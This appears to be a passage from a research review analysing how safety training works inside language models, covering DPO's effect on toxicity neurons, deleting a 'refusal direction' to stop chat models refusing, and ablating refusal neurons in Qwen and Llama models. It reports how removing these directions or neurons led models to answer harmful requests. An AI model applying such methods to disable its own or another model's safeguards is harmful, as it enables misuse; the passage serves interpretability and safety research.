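Lee and colleagues' account covers only neurons like the one in the top row. Yang and colleagues identified several anti-toxic vectors by reversing their signs and finding that the reversed vectors promoted swear words. These neurons therefore lower the scores of swear words when their activation is positive, so a vector can be anti-toxic without promoting polite words.

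Between 52% and 58% of all neurons lowered their toxic projection after DPO. The rest raised it. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO balances opposing effects across the network, with a small net reduction left over. They then patched in the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, adding one group at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B the toxicity scores, which come from a different tool from Lee and colleagues', were as follows:

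| Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity score | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.496 | 0% |
| 7 neurons that promote toxic words, patched | 0.491 | 2% |
| 256 neurons most aligned with the probe, patched | 0.488 | 3% |
| Toxic vector, positive activation | 0.488 | 3% |
| + anti-toxic vector, negative activation | 0.465 | 12% |
| + toxic vector, negative activation | 0.391 | 41% |
| + anti-toxic vector, positive activation (all four groups) | 0.278 | 85% |
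| After DPO | 0.241 | 100% |

Patching all of the roughly 61,000 neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations had no more effect than patching 256. So Lee and colleagues' explanation fails for this model even when extended to include every active neuron that leans toward toxicity.

The groups are almost equal in size and in how much they lower the projection, but adding the last group to the patch cut the toxicity score 14 times as much as patching the first. Either the groups differ in ways that the projection doesn't measure, or the effects compound as more neurons change. Yang and colleagues report patching the groups only in this order, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

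In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO itself had, as expected, since the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO shifted toward toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched in only those neurons, toxicity rose in all four models, including from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama and from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2. However, GPT-2 also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Both sets of neurons therefore affect the output in the expected direction.

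### Opposing changes and standing pushes

Cancellation is opposition between parts of the finished model. Yang and colleagues measured opposing *changes*, which are a different quantity.

The neuron in the top row of the four-neuron table counts as reducing toxicity because its projection fell from 1.0 to 0.8, but it still pushes toward toxicity after training. Likewise, a neuron that went from −1.2 to −1.0 would count as raising toxicity even though it still pushed against it. If the trained model contained only the four neurons in the table, their pushes would total +0.9 toward toxicity and −1.5 away from it. The changes alone, four reductions of 0.2, don't show this opposition.

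To find out whether low toxicity depends on one side outweighing the other, researchers would need to ablate the neurons that push against toxicity in the trained model and compare the result with random ablations, as proposed earlier for refusal. Yang and colleagues patched only the untrained models. Lee and colleagues came closer by altering trained models, but they strengthened the toxic side instead of weakening the opposing one.

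### How much of the pattern is chance?

We would also expect a near-even split if DPO had disturbed the neurons roughly at random. Any small change to the weights slightly alters the activations, and about half of these alterations will happen to lower the model's projection on any chosen direction, whether or not that direction represents toxicity.

The split is at least partly systematic. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, and that many independent coin flips would almost never land more than 0.3 percentage points from 50%. Yang and colleagues found 53%. Neurons aren't independent, because they read from the same residual stream, but there must have been some systematic tilt because toxicity fell.

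Random changes with a small average shift toward lower toxicity would be enough to produce this pattern. Suppose each neuron's Δ is drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.075 and a standard deviation of 1. Then 53% of neurons lower the toxic projection. Averaged over all neurons, the reductions come to 0.44 and the increases to 0.36, for a net reduction of about 0.08. On a graph, this would look like two large, nearly balanced forces, although the example contains only one small systematic effect and noise.

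Several of Yang and colleagues' results favor this reading. The change in a neuron's activation had almost no correlation with its vector's alignment with the toxicity probe (0.001 to 0.004), and they describe the activation shifts as "largely random". In Llama, each of the four groups contains about a quarter of the neurons whose toxic projection fell, as two coin flips would give. The way the groups are defined guarantees that each group's activations move in the right direction, so that result is not evidence against this reading. If a neuron's vector points toward toxicity and hardly changes, its toxic projection can fall only if its activation falls.

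In a side experiment on GPT-2, Yang and colleagues replaced the single probe with three perpendicular directions, each representing a different kind of toxic language. For 74.3% of neurons, the projection fell on at least one direction and rose on another. The figure would be 75% if each projection were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. Whether a neuron reduces toxicity thus seems to depend largely on which aspect of toxicity one measures.

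Some evidence, however, suggests that DPO does more than disturb neurons blindly. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues plotted how much each neuron's activation changed under DPO against its alignment with a toxicity probe. Activations changed most in neurons that pointed strongly toward or away from toxicity, and least in neutral ones. A blind disturbance shouldn't affect neurons differently according to their relation to toxicity. But the prompts were toxic, so the aligned neurons may have been more active to begin with, and more active neurons may change more under any disturbance. The plot also shows only the size of the changes, not whether they helped.

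A random control would settle much of this. Researchers could shuffle DPO's weight changes within each matrix, which would keep their overall size but destroy their pattern, and then repeat the analysis. They would count the neurons that lower the toxic projection, patch in only those, and measure toxicity. Yang and colleagues chose which neurons to patch by whether their changes helped, and choosing the helpful half of a random set of changes might reduce toxicity too. Another control would use DPO to teach a preference unrelated to toxicity, such as one for shorter sentences.

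Yang and colleagues ran neither control. They also didn't patch the helpful and unhelpful neurons together, which would show whether the difference between their effects reproduces the effect of DPO. It may not in Llama, because patching the helpful neurons alone lowered toxicity only to 0.278, compared with 0.241 for DPO, and adding the unhelpful ones should raise it. The rest of DPO's reduction may come from the attention layers, or from variation between prompts that is lost when patching in averages.

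Opposing changes also aren't needed to reduce toxicity. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues adjusted just over half of Llama's neurons by 1% each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity, without changing the weights. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, though the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text. Since these adjustments lowered the score as much as DPO did, the changes in DPO that increase toxicity are probably a side effect of training.

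Yang and colleagues argue that because DPO spreads its changes so thinly, small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring the harmful behavior back. Under the noise-plus-tilt picture, however, undoing a random tenth of the changes would shrink both the reductions and the increases, from 0.44 and 0.36 to about 0.40 and 0.33, and reduce the net benefit by only a tenth. To do much more harm, a disruption would have to selectively affect the helpful changes.

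### From swearing to refusing

Yang and colleagues expect other safety training that contrasts two kinds of output to produce similar neuron groups, but they tested only toxicity. Refusal differs from toxicity in ways that matter for the argument.

Toxicity in these experiments is largely a matter of word choice, so a single neuron can contribute directly to the unwanted behavior by raising the score of a swear word. Explaining how to commit a crime takes knowledge and many correct steps, which no single vector could supply, and the words involved may all be harmless. A "toxic neuron" therefore has no obvious counterpart among neurons that promote compliance with harmful requests. A model can also become less toxic just by choosing milder words, whereas a chat assistant must recognize a harmful request and switch to a different kind of answer. Tests on refusal itself, such as Liu and colleagues'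 work on 50 neurons, are therefore more direct evidence.

The models were also trained differently. Lee and Yang and their colleagues applied DPO directly to pretrained models. In the Olmo 3 model that Latif and colleagues followed, the drop in unsafe answers came from supervised fine-tuning, so a mechanism specific to DPO might explain little about how that model learned to refuse.

Reduced toxicity also carries over between languages better than resistance to malicious instructions. Li and colleagues trained mGPT with only English examples, and its average chance of producing a toxic continuation across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. They attribute this to the toxic neurons, which respond to toxic prompts in many languages and promote toxic words in several at once. Earlier studies they cite found that training models to resist malicious instructions carries over poorly between languages.

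Fine-tuning affects these models only partly as it affects chat models. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues briefly trained GPT-2 medium, after DPO, on a few toxic examples, which restored 46% of the lost toxicity on prompts from a separate dataset. The ability to produce toxic text had clearly survived DPO, as harmful abilities survive safety training in chat models. A larger set of harmless examples raised the toxicity score only from 0.224 to 0.237, compared with 0.513 before DPO. Gemma-2B regained about a quarter of its lost toxicity with either kind of data. The models and amounts of training differ too much for a strict comparison, but harmless fine-tuning undid much less of GPT-2's reduction in toxicity than it did of refusal in some of Cao and colleagues' copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

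## What removing the refusal direction shows

Much of the research on refusal starts from one experiment. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) deleted one direction from the residual stream of chat models and found that the models stopped refusing. Reblitz-Richardson, among others, cites this result as a sign that safety training is shallow. The result is strong evidence for part of that claim, but it doesn't establish whether refusal works by cancellation.

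### Deleting a direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues gave each model harmful and harmless requests and recorded its residual-stream states before it began to answer. They then took the difference between the two averages, a method called difference-in-means:

r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests)

If r̂ is the same vector scaled to length 1, then r̂ · x measures how far a state x lies along the refusal direction. Deleting the direction means subtracting exactly that part:

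x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In a stream with only two dimensions, deleting the direction (1, 0) from the state (3, 4) would leave (0, 4), with everything perpendicular to that direction unchanged. The researchers deleted the refusal direction throughout the network so that no later component could use it.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" tested 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, removing the refusal direction r cut the share of answers containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that an automated classifier rated as safe fell from 97% to 15%. When r was instead added to the models' states on 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, one Gemma model replied that such information could be dangerous.

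The deletion did little other damage. Scores on most standard tests of ability changed by less than 1% on average, but every model lost between 1 and 6 points on TruthfulQA, a test about misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A modified model could still write out a refusal sentence when asked to repeat one, so the deletion didn't work by blocking particular words.

Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate vectors for each model and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests. They call the result an "existence proof". It shows that a direction with these effects exists, but not that it is the only one or that every refusal depends on it.

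Some results in the same paper suggest that something other than the deleted direction can also prevent harmful answers, at least in Llama-2. Llama-2 models come with default instructions to be safe and ethical. With the direction deleted, the largest Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of a second set of 159 harmful requests without these instructions, but to only 4.4% with them. The same instructions made little difference to two Qwen models.

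### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that produce refusals when added and end them when deleted. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions. A cone here contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions in non-negative amounts. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the directions they sampled from the larger cones had little effect.

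A cone could come from a single refusal mechanism with a narrow margin, rather than from several mechanisms. Suppose the decision depended only on how far the state lies along one central direction. Deleting another direction, at an angle θ to the central one, would still remove a fraction cos²θ of that signal, which is half at 45°. Deleting any one edge of a five-dimensional cone centered on that direction would remove a fifth. A model that stopped refusing after losing a fifth of its refusal signal would have a narrower margin than the cancellation model in the earlier example, which can lose a quarter of its refusal push.

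Wollschläger and colleagues have better evidence for separate mechanisms. They noticed that deleting one of two perpendicular directions can weaken the other in later layers, so they searched for refusal directions where deleting one leaves the others unchanged throughout the network, and found several. Deleting any one of these produced more harmful answers than intervening on a random direction. In a small Gemma model, deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting one.

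However, the search optimized all of these directions toward the same sample answers, which came from models with the difference-in-means direction deleted or added. Wollschläger and colleagues note that these shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Deleting a single direction has much less effect in some newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, deleted one difference-in-means direction from several of Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B then gave harmful answers to 65% of harmful requests, but the rate was only 7% for Qwen3-8B and 6% for Qwen3-14B, which reason at length before they answer. Deleting several directions raised the rate to 73% for Qwen3-8B but only to 19% for Qwen3-14B. Deleting random directions had no effect on either Qwen3 model.

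Winninger considers measurement the study's main weakness, because changing a judge's instructions can change its scores and some answers are hard to grade, such as a bomb recipe whose main ingredient is soap. Still, grading alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 65% and 7%. Arditi and colleagues had warned that their finding might not carry over to larger, proprietary or future models.

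### Recognizing harm and declining to help

The difference-in-means method can't separate harm from refusal, because the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by studying harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the model's state for an answered harmful request resembled its states for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer, it resembled the states for harmless requests that the model answers. The state thus reflects harmfulness at the end of the request and the decision to answer or refuse a few tokens later. In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between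 the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to show that the directions do different things. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

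The change to "Certainly" is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgment. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so adding the direction could have favored the word regardless of how the model judged the request. When a reader of the team's online summary questioned what counts as a refusal in this test, the team replied that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal tokens.

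Reblitz-Richardson studied the link between the two stages in an Olmo 3 model by patching parts of its representation of moral content from one request into a matched one. The larger the patch, the more the model's moral judgments followed it. Patching a single harm direction, however, affected refusals about as much as larger patches did. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than the broader content behind moral judgments. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B appeared to depend on that broader content, so the finding may not apply to other models. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, so that recognizing harm leads more reliably to a refusal.

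The distinction may also help with a disagreement about where the refusal direction comes from. Arditi and colleagues found that base models' states lie further along the chat model's refusal direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones. They concluded that safety training repurposes an existing direction. But Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.155 between the direction in the base model and the direction in the finished model, which suggests that the finished model's direction is mostly new. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that the base model's direction has only limited effect in the finished model.

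These findings are compatible. If the average harmful and harmless states in a base model are 10 units apart, a cosine similarity of 0.155 puts them 1.55 units apart along the chat model's direction. That difference is easy to detect if states otherwise vary little along that direction. A base model could therefore represent harm weakly along this direction without using the direction to refuse.

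### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests for hate speech or help with crime, of questions too vague to answer, and of requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

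Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect in Gemma and in the Llama and Qwen models tested. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The main difference was in the wording of the refusals. Some directions produced warnings about illegality, while others produced expressions of confusion or reminders that the model isn't human. In the main comparison, most of the directions made the models refuse at least 90% of all requests, which left little room for refusal rates to differ. But adding the directions at lower strength also raised both kinds of refusal together.

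Deleting the directions revealed larger differences. Without the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, impossible to fulfill or based on a false idea of what the model is. Joad and colleagues also tested prompts that the models had originally refused. Deleting the direction for one kind of refusal ended fewer than a quarter of these refusals in 27 of 33 cases, while deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds ended 70% to 87% of them.

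Joad and colleagues infer that all refusals share a common core, with additional parts for each kind. They found the same pattern using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a state into a sum of many features, most of them inactive at any time. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal and others in only one or a few. Some caution about the exact figures is warranted because deleting the main safety direction ended at most 14% of refusals on the mixed pool, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total loss of safety refusals in the other test.

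*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compares Gemma-2-9B's refusals of harmful requests with its refusals to reveal information about itself, such as its hidden instructions. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75° apart. A direction computed with Arditi and colleagues' method had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the direction for harmful requests and 0.24 with the direction for information about the model.

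When Khindkar and Povarova switched off the autoencoder features most closely tied to harmful requests, the model's refusal rate on those requests fell from 100% to 55%, but it still refused every question about itself. When they switched off the features tied to questions about the model, its refusal rate on those questions fell from 100% to 35%, while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell only to 95%.

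These rates come from a classifier that looks for typical phrases. The change was smaller when a language model judged the answers. With the harm-related features off, it still classed 75% of the answers to harmful requests as refusals or deflections. With the other set off, outright refusals of questions about the model fell from 65% to 40%, but deflections rose from 35% to 50%. So many of the refusals that the classifier no longer counted had only changed in wording. The samples were also small, with 20 prompts of each kind, so a single answer changes a rate by five percentage points.

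In another experiment, the researchers added the harmful-request direction while the model responded to questions about itself. The model kept refusing, but its use of words and phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 when they added random directions. Part of the refusal direction thus controls how a refusal sounds, so a change along it needn't change whether the model helps.

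### From a deleted direction to a mechanism

The deletion experiments show that refusal in many open models depends on a small part of activation space. The residual stream of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has 5,120 dimensions, and deleting one direction or a handful stops most refusals in many models of this type.

These results also show that models trained to refuse keep the ability to give harmful help, since deleting a direction can't teach a model anything. This is further evidence against the idea that safety training removes the ability. Epifantsev and colleagues found that deleting the direction hardly changed the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, so that knowledge doesn't depend on the direction. The modified models' answers to harmful requests didn't always help, though. One of Arditi and colleagues' models answered a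 request for bomb-making instructions with a useless mixture based on baking soda.

The experiments don't show how many weights produce a refusal, because any number of attention heads and neurons can write along the refusal direction. If a state has a value of 10 along that direction, one neuron might have contributed all of it, or a thousand neurons might have contributed 0.01 each. Deleting the direction removes the 10 in both cases.

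Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights can have exactly the same effect as deleting the refusal direction from the activations. The change is mathematically simple, but it affects every matrix that writes to the residual stream and can alter a large share of the model's weights. The thin-suppression argument requires that only a few parts of the model be responsible for refusal, and the existence of a single refusal direction is not evidence for that. To find out how many parts are responsible, researchers have to examine the neurons and attention heads that write to the direction.

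Nor do the experiments show that a push toward compliance was active while the model was refusing. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two models with a refusal gap of +2, the deleted direction carries the whole push toward refusal:

| | Refusal push | Compliance push | Gap before | Gap after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | +8 | −6 | +2 | −6 |
| Gating, and the gate needs the direction | +2.5 | −0.5, then −6 | +2 | −6 |
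| Gating, and the gate doesn't need it | +2.5 | −0.5 | +2 | −0.5 |

The gap turns negative in every row, so none of the models refuses any longer. Under cancellation, the −6 was already there before the deletion. If the gate depends on the direction, the −6 appears only because the deletion opened the gate. Otherwise the gate stays closed, and the model might deflect or give an empty answer instead of real help.

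The opposite test, adding the refusal direction on a harmless request, is just as ambiguous, because the added direction could either outweigh the push toward answering or suppress it.

Deleting the refusal direction puts one limit on where cancellation could happen. If the pushes toward refusal and compliance opposed each other only along that direction, deleting it would erase both. So a compliance push that takes over after the deletion must lie at least partly along other directions, or arise only once the refusal direction is gone.

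To help distinguish cancellation from gating, researchers could add up what the compliance-promoting components contribute to the refusal gap, once in the intact model and once with the refusal direction deleted. In the example, the total would be −6 both times under cancellation, but would go from −0.5 to −6 if the deletion opened a gate. Arditi and colleagues traced which attention heads write most strongly to the refusal direction in one small model, but that covers only the refusal side.

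The measurement would also have to account for backup refusal features. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues, who found features that stay dormant until an experimenter suppresses other refusal features. If such features became active after the deletion, the remaining gap would understate how strongly the model had come to favor compliance.

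## Opposing neurons in refusal

Liu and colleagues looked for the individual neurons that produce refusals in a model, and they make the most direct claim that refusal is a form of opposition. They argue that a pretrained model tends to comply with requests, and that safety training routes signals through a small set of neurons that counteract this tendency. If so, removing those neurons should restore the tendency to comply.

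### Scoring each neuron

Their method compares two runs of the same model. In one, the model reads a harmful request. In the other, it reads a version whose harmful words are harder for it to recognize. Because the refusal gap F is a sum of what the components write, the difference in F between the runs is a sum too:

ΔF ≈ c₁Δm₁ + c₂Δm₂ + c₃Δm₃ + …,  with cᵢ = d · vᵢ

Here Δmᵢ is the change in neuron i's activation, and the coupling cᵢ measures how far the neuron's fixed vector vᵢ points toward refusal tokens and away from compliance tokens. Their product, cᵢΔmᵢ, is the neuron's signed importance. The formula is approximate because it leaves out the attention layers, but it is fast to compute. The couplings come from the weights and the Δm values from two runs, so researchers can rank hundreds of thousands of neurons without ablating each one.

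Five invented neurons show what the signs do:

| Neuron | Coupling c | Activation m, original → altered request | Push on F, original request (c·m) | Signed importance (c·Δm) | Direct effect of ablation on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 3 → 1 | +6 | −4 | −6 |
| B | −2 | −3 → −1 | +6 | −4 | −6 |
| C | −2 | 0 → 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| D | −2 | 3 → 1 | −6 | +4 | +6 |
| E | 0 | 1 → 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

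A ranking by the size of Δm alone would put E first, although E has no direct influence on the refusal gap. It would also rank A and D equally, although ablating both would leave F unchanged. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons by Δm alone, they found that ablating the top 50 lowered the gap less than ablating the top 10, because the extra 40 included neurons whose activity lowers the gap.

Signed importance discards E and gives A and D opposite signs. But Liu and colleagues sort their neurons by absolute value, which ignores the sign and could mix A and D again. The 20 top-ranked neurons they list for Qwen3-4B do all have negative scores, like A, B and C.

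### Fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B

Of the 50 highest-ranked neurons in Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues label the 22 with positive couplings as promoting refusal and the 28 with negative couplings as suppressing compliance.

A neuron with a negative coupling works against compliance only if its activation is also negative, as in neuron B. Neuron C would get the same label for a different reason. It promotes compliance but is inactive during a refusal, which would suggest gating.

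Ablating the two top-ranked neurons, which both have negative couplings, lowered the gap by about 14% on the prompts Liu and colleagues had used to find the neurons. Unless the effect was indirect, at least one of the two behaved like B. Liu and colleagues call the 22 and the 28 a "push-pull" arrangement, but if most of the 28 resemble B, both groups push toward refusal, and whatever opposes them must be somewhere else.

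Ablating the 50 neurons cut the gap by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. On 200 new harmful requests, ablating the 50 neurons cut the gap by 57%. When Liu and colleagues copied the neurons' activations from harmful requests into runs on six harmless ones, the model refused all six. Copying the original activations into runs on the altered requests restored the whole gap.

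Results for smaller sets of neurons are less stable. The ten top-ranked neurons accounted for 2% of the gap on the new requests but 56% in a separate comparison of methods.

The neurons also seem tied to particular words. When Liu and colleagues measured the gap with a different refusal token, only 30% of the selected neurons stayed the same. The sets of 50 neurons behind successive tokens of a refusal shared only 1 to 5 neurons. Neurons that represent a general decision not to help should depend much less on which word comes next.

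### Three of 520, or 12 of 14?

One experiment in the paper suggests that ablating the 50 neurons leaves the model safe, and another seems to suggest that it makes the model comply with almost everything. The results for the ablated Qwen3-4B are as follows:

| Measure | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer changed | 520 | 80% |
| Refusals that "flipped to compliance" | 14 | 12 (86%) |
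| Stock refusal became a warning | 520 | 296 (57%) |
| Stock refusal became an unclear answer | 520 | 96 (18%) |
| Harmful compliance | 520 | 3 (0.6%) |

If the true rate of compliance were 0.6%, 12 compliant answers out of 14 would be practically impossible, so the two counts must measure different things or involve very different prompts. Most likely, any answer without a stock refusal counted as compliance in the smaller experiment. Its 86% compliance rate is close to the 80% of answers that changed form in the larger experiment. Liu and colleagues cut off answers in the smaller experiment after 60 tokens, which makes it hard to tell a warning from help. They also report that all 12 refusals in a small Llama model flipped when they ablated 1,000 neurons, but roughly half of the resulting text was garbled, so an answer could count as flipped without giving usable help.

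In the larger experiment, the true rate of harmful compliance could be above 0.6%, because some of the 96 unclear answers began as the requested article or story before changing course. Even if every unclear answer were harmful, the rate would be no higher than 19%. It could also be below 0.6%, because all three answers labeled as compliance contained disclaimers, and the one that Liu and colleagues quote reads like another warning.

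Their labels are also sensitive to wording. They report that the ablation "improved" seven answers about suicide, but in their examples the model switched from "I am unable to provide" to "I cannot provide", which changed the label from unclear to refusal.

Similarly, the ablations in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* reduced refusal rates in the four Llama models by 44% to 79% but barely raised harmfulness scores. Harmfulness rose more in the Qwen models, so some of the lost refusals there probably became harmful answers.

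These results support only part of the thin-suppression argument. In Qwen3-4B, few neurons are responsible for the wording of a refusal, so the argument is right about the stock phrases. But it also assumes that removing the responsible parts restores harmful compliance, which is false for these 50 neurons. An evaluation that searched for refusal phrases would wrongly suggest that the model's safety had collapsed, because most responses would lecture the user about the law without using those phrases.

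Liu and colleagues conclude that a thin refusal template covers a sturdier layer of warnings learned in pretraining. The warnings survived the ablation of 500 neurons, which is good evidence that other parts of the model produce them. Their survival isn't evidence that they come from pretraining, because safety training could also have taught them, for example through the attention layers. Giving the same requests to the base model would help settle this.

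### Does anything push back?

Ablating 50 neurons left about a third of the gap, so any contributions toward compliance were too weak to outweigh the remaining contributions toward refusal. Ablating 1,000 neurons reversed the gap. But removing the strongest contributors to one side would eventually reverse almost any sum, even a sum of random contributions, so we can learn little from the reversal alone.

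The size of the drop is more informative. Before each ablation, Liu and colleagues added up the chosen neurons' contributions toward refusal. This sum predicts the drop if the rest of the model doesn't react. In Qwen3-4B, the measured drop was within 4% of the prediction for 50 neurons and within 9% for 1,000. If the neurons had acted as a gate, and ablating them had activated a new push toward compliance, the drop should have been much larger than predicted. So most of the push toward compliance after ablation was already present before it, as cancellation requires.

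In Llama-3.2-3B, the measured drop exceeded the prediction by 11% when 50 neurons were ablated and by 37% when 1,000 were. Later components did react to the ablation in this model, although the garbled text suggests that the larger ablation damaged the model in general.

Liu and colleagues also report a result closer to the test proposed earlier, which was to ablate the compliance side and see whether refusal strengthens. They compared their ranking with gradient methods, which score a neuron by how sensitive the gap is to its activation. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the ten neurons that the simplest gradient method ranked highest raised the gap by 32%, so those neurons had been suppressing refusal. Ablating the top 50 from the same list lowered the gap by 32%, so this ranking also mixes neurons from the two sides.

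Cancellation predicts this result, but the evidence is limited. It comes from one small model and concerns only the start of the answer, and Liu and colleagues report no random control. The effect is also modest, whereas in the worked example of cancellation, removing the compliance push multiplied the gap by four.

The claim that refusal opposes something *from pretraining* has less support. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B already leaned toward refusal on this measure, so safety training strengthened an existing tendency in that model.

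Other research also examines how much of refusal existed before safety training. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on artificial copying tasks and then taught them to refuse some of the tasks. Refusal relied on the components that had mattered most for the original tasks, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that safety training uses existing neurons. The mostly new refusal direction that Reblitz-Richardson found lies in a part of the residual stream where activations otherwise vary very little. The two findings are compatible, since existing components can learn to write along a new direction.

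### Other behaviors and other models

Liu and colleagues applied the same method to eight behaviors of Qwen3-4B. Apart from refusal, ablating the neurons it found affected only sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim), cutting the corresponding gap by 80%. The method also found highly ranked neurons for choice of language, factual recall, step-by-step reasoning, math, tool use and code, but ablating them had no effect.

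Liu and colleagues infer that opposing neurons exist only where later training opposes a tendency from pretraining and the opposition is concentrated in the MLP layers. However, they judged which behaviors involve opposition rather than measuring it, and their table and text are inconsistent on tool use. The rule rests on only two positive cases out of eight, so a few such problems could undermine it.

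One result outside Qwen does fit the rule well. In SmolLM3-3B, ablating the neurons associated with code made the model write more code, as if those neurons had been suppressing code output.

The sycophancy experiments also show that ablating neurons can change the first word of an answer without affecting the model's knowledge. Liu and colleagues ablated ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B and then asked whether the capital of France was London. The model first agreed, then said that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and Paris is the capital of France. The gap between "No" and "Yes" was negative at the start of the answer, but by the seventh token it was higher than in the unmodified model.

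Those neurons seem to make the model doubt whatever statement came before, whether the user or the model made it, rather than simply oppose agreement. Ablating 10 of them reduced the model's rate of correcting false claims from 52% to zero. Ablating 20 stopped the model from abandoning its own correct answers when a user challenged them, which it had done 37% of the time.

Results for refusal vary widely between models. In this comparison, ablating 50 neurons cut the gap by 61% in Qwen3-4B, 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, and not at all in Gemma-2-9B. Across 13 models, the ablation worked better in models whose last layer contributed more to the gap relative to everything before it (R² = 0.81).

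In Gemma-2, MLP neurons in earlier layers seem to write a refusal signal, but attention layers offset it before it reaches the output. This would mean that the signal from these neurons is cancelled and the model refuses by some other route. The method is less reliable for Gemma-2 because the model rescales each component's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the simple formula for the coupling can select the wrong neurons.

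### A steady push from the MLP layers

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied whole attention and MLP layers instead of neurons. They deleted the refusal direction from the output of individual layers in four models and searched for a subset of layers where this had the same effect as deleting it from the residual stream. Between 28% and 48% of the layers they considered reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect. They measured the share of answers that an automated classifier rated as harmful, which is closer to measuring harmful compliance than counting refusal phrases is.

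They call these mechanisms sparse, but the mechanisms contain far more than 50 neurons. The subset for Qwen3-4B contains four attention layers and seven MLP layers, and the MLP layers alone have about 68,000 neurons. All of these layers come earlier than most of Liu and colleagues' neurons. One reading that fits both studies is that a broad set of earlier components determines whether the model helps, and a few late neurons then determine the wording. Deleting the direction from the layers outside the subset still produced 35% of the full effect in Qwen3-4B, so even this larger set doesn't account for the whole effect.

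MLP layers generally pushed toward refusal on both harmful and harmless requests. Attention layers tended to push toward refusal on harmful requests, but on harmless ones several contributed little or pushed against it. Siu and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers supply a constant refusal signal and that attention adjusts the total according to the content of the request.

If so, the opposition is strongest when the model answers. Suppose the MLP layers always write +20 along the refusal direction, while attention writes +10 on harmful requests and −15 on harmless ones. The totals are 30 for harmful requests and 5 for harmless ones. Attention adds to the MLP layers' push toward refusal on harmful requests and offsets most of it on harmless ones.

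This depends on treating zero as the neutral point, which may be wrong. If the model refuses only when the total exceeds 20, the constant +20 favors neither refusal nor compliance, and only the attention layers carry information about the request. The constant part may also serve other purposes. Deleting the direction from every layer considered lowered Phi-4-mini's score on a test of general knowledge by 22 points.

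Siu and colleagues also report that two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B "actively write against the refusal direction", but their score does not show that these layers supply the missing push toward compliance. The score is a layer's average output along the refusal direction on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. A layer that writes +5 on harmful requests and +8 on harmless ones scores −3, even though it pushes toward refusal on both. That would also explain why deleting the direction from these two layers helped to produce harmful answers. If the layers had been pushing toward compliance, the deletion should have strengthened refusal.

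### Safety features that other features silence

So far, the question has been whether refusal suppresses something. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) instead investigated whether something suppresses refusal. They used transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using many more units, called features, about 99% of which are inactive on any given prompt.

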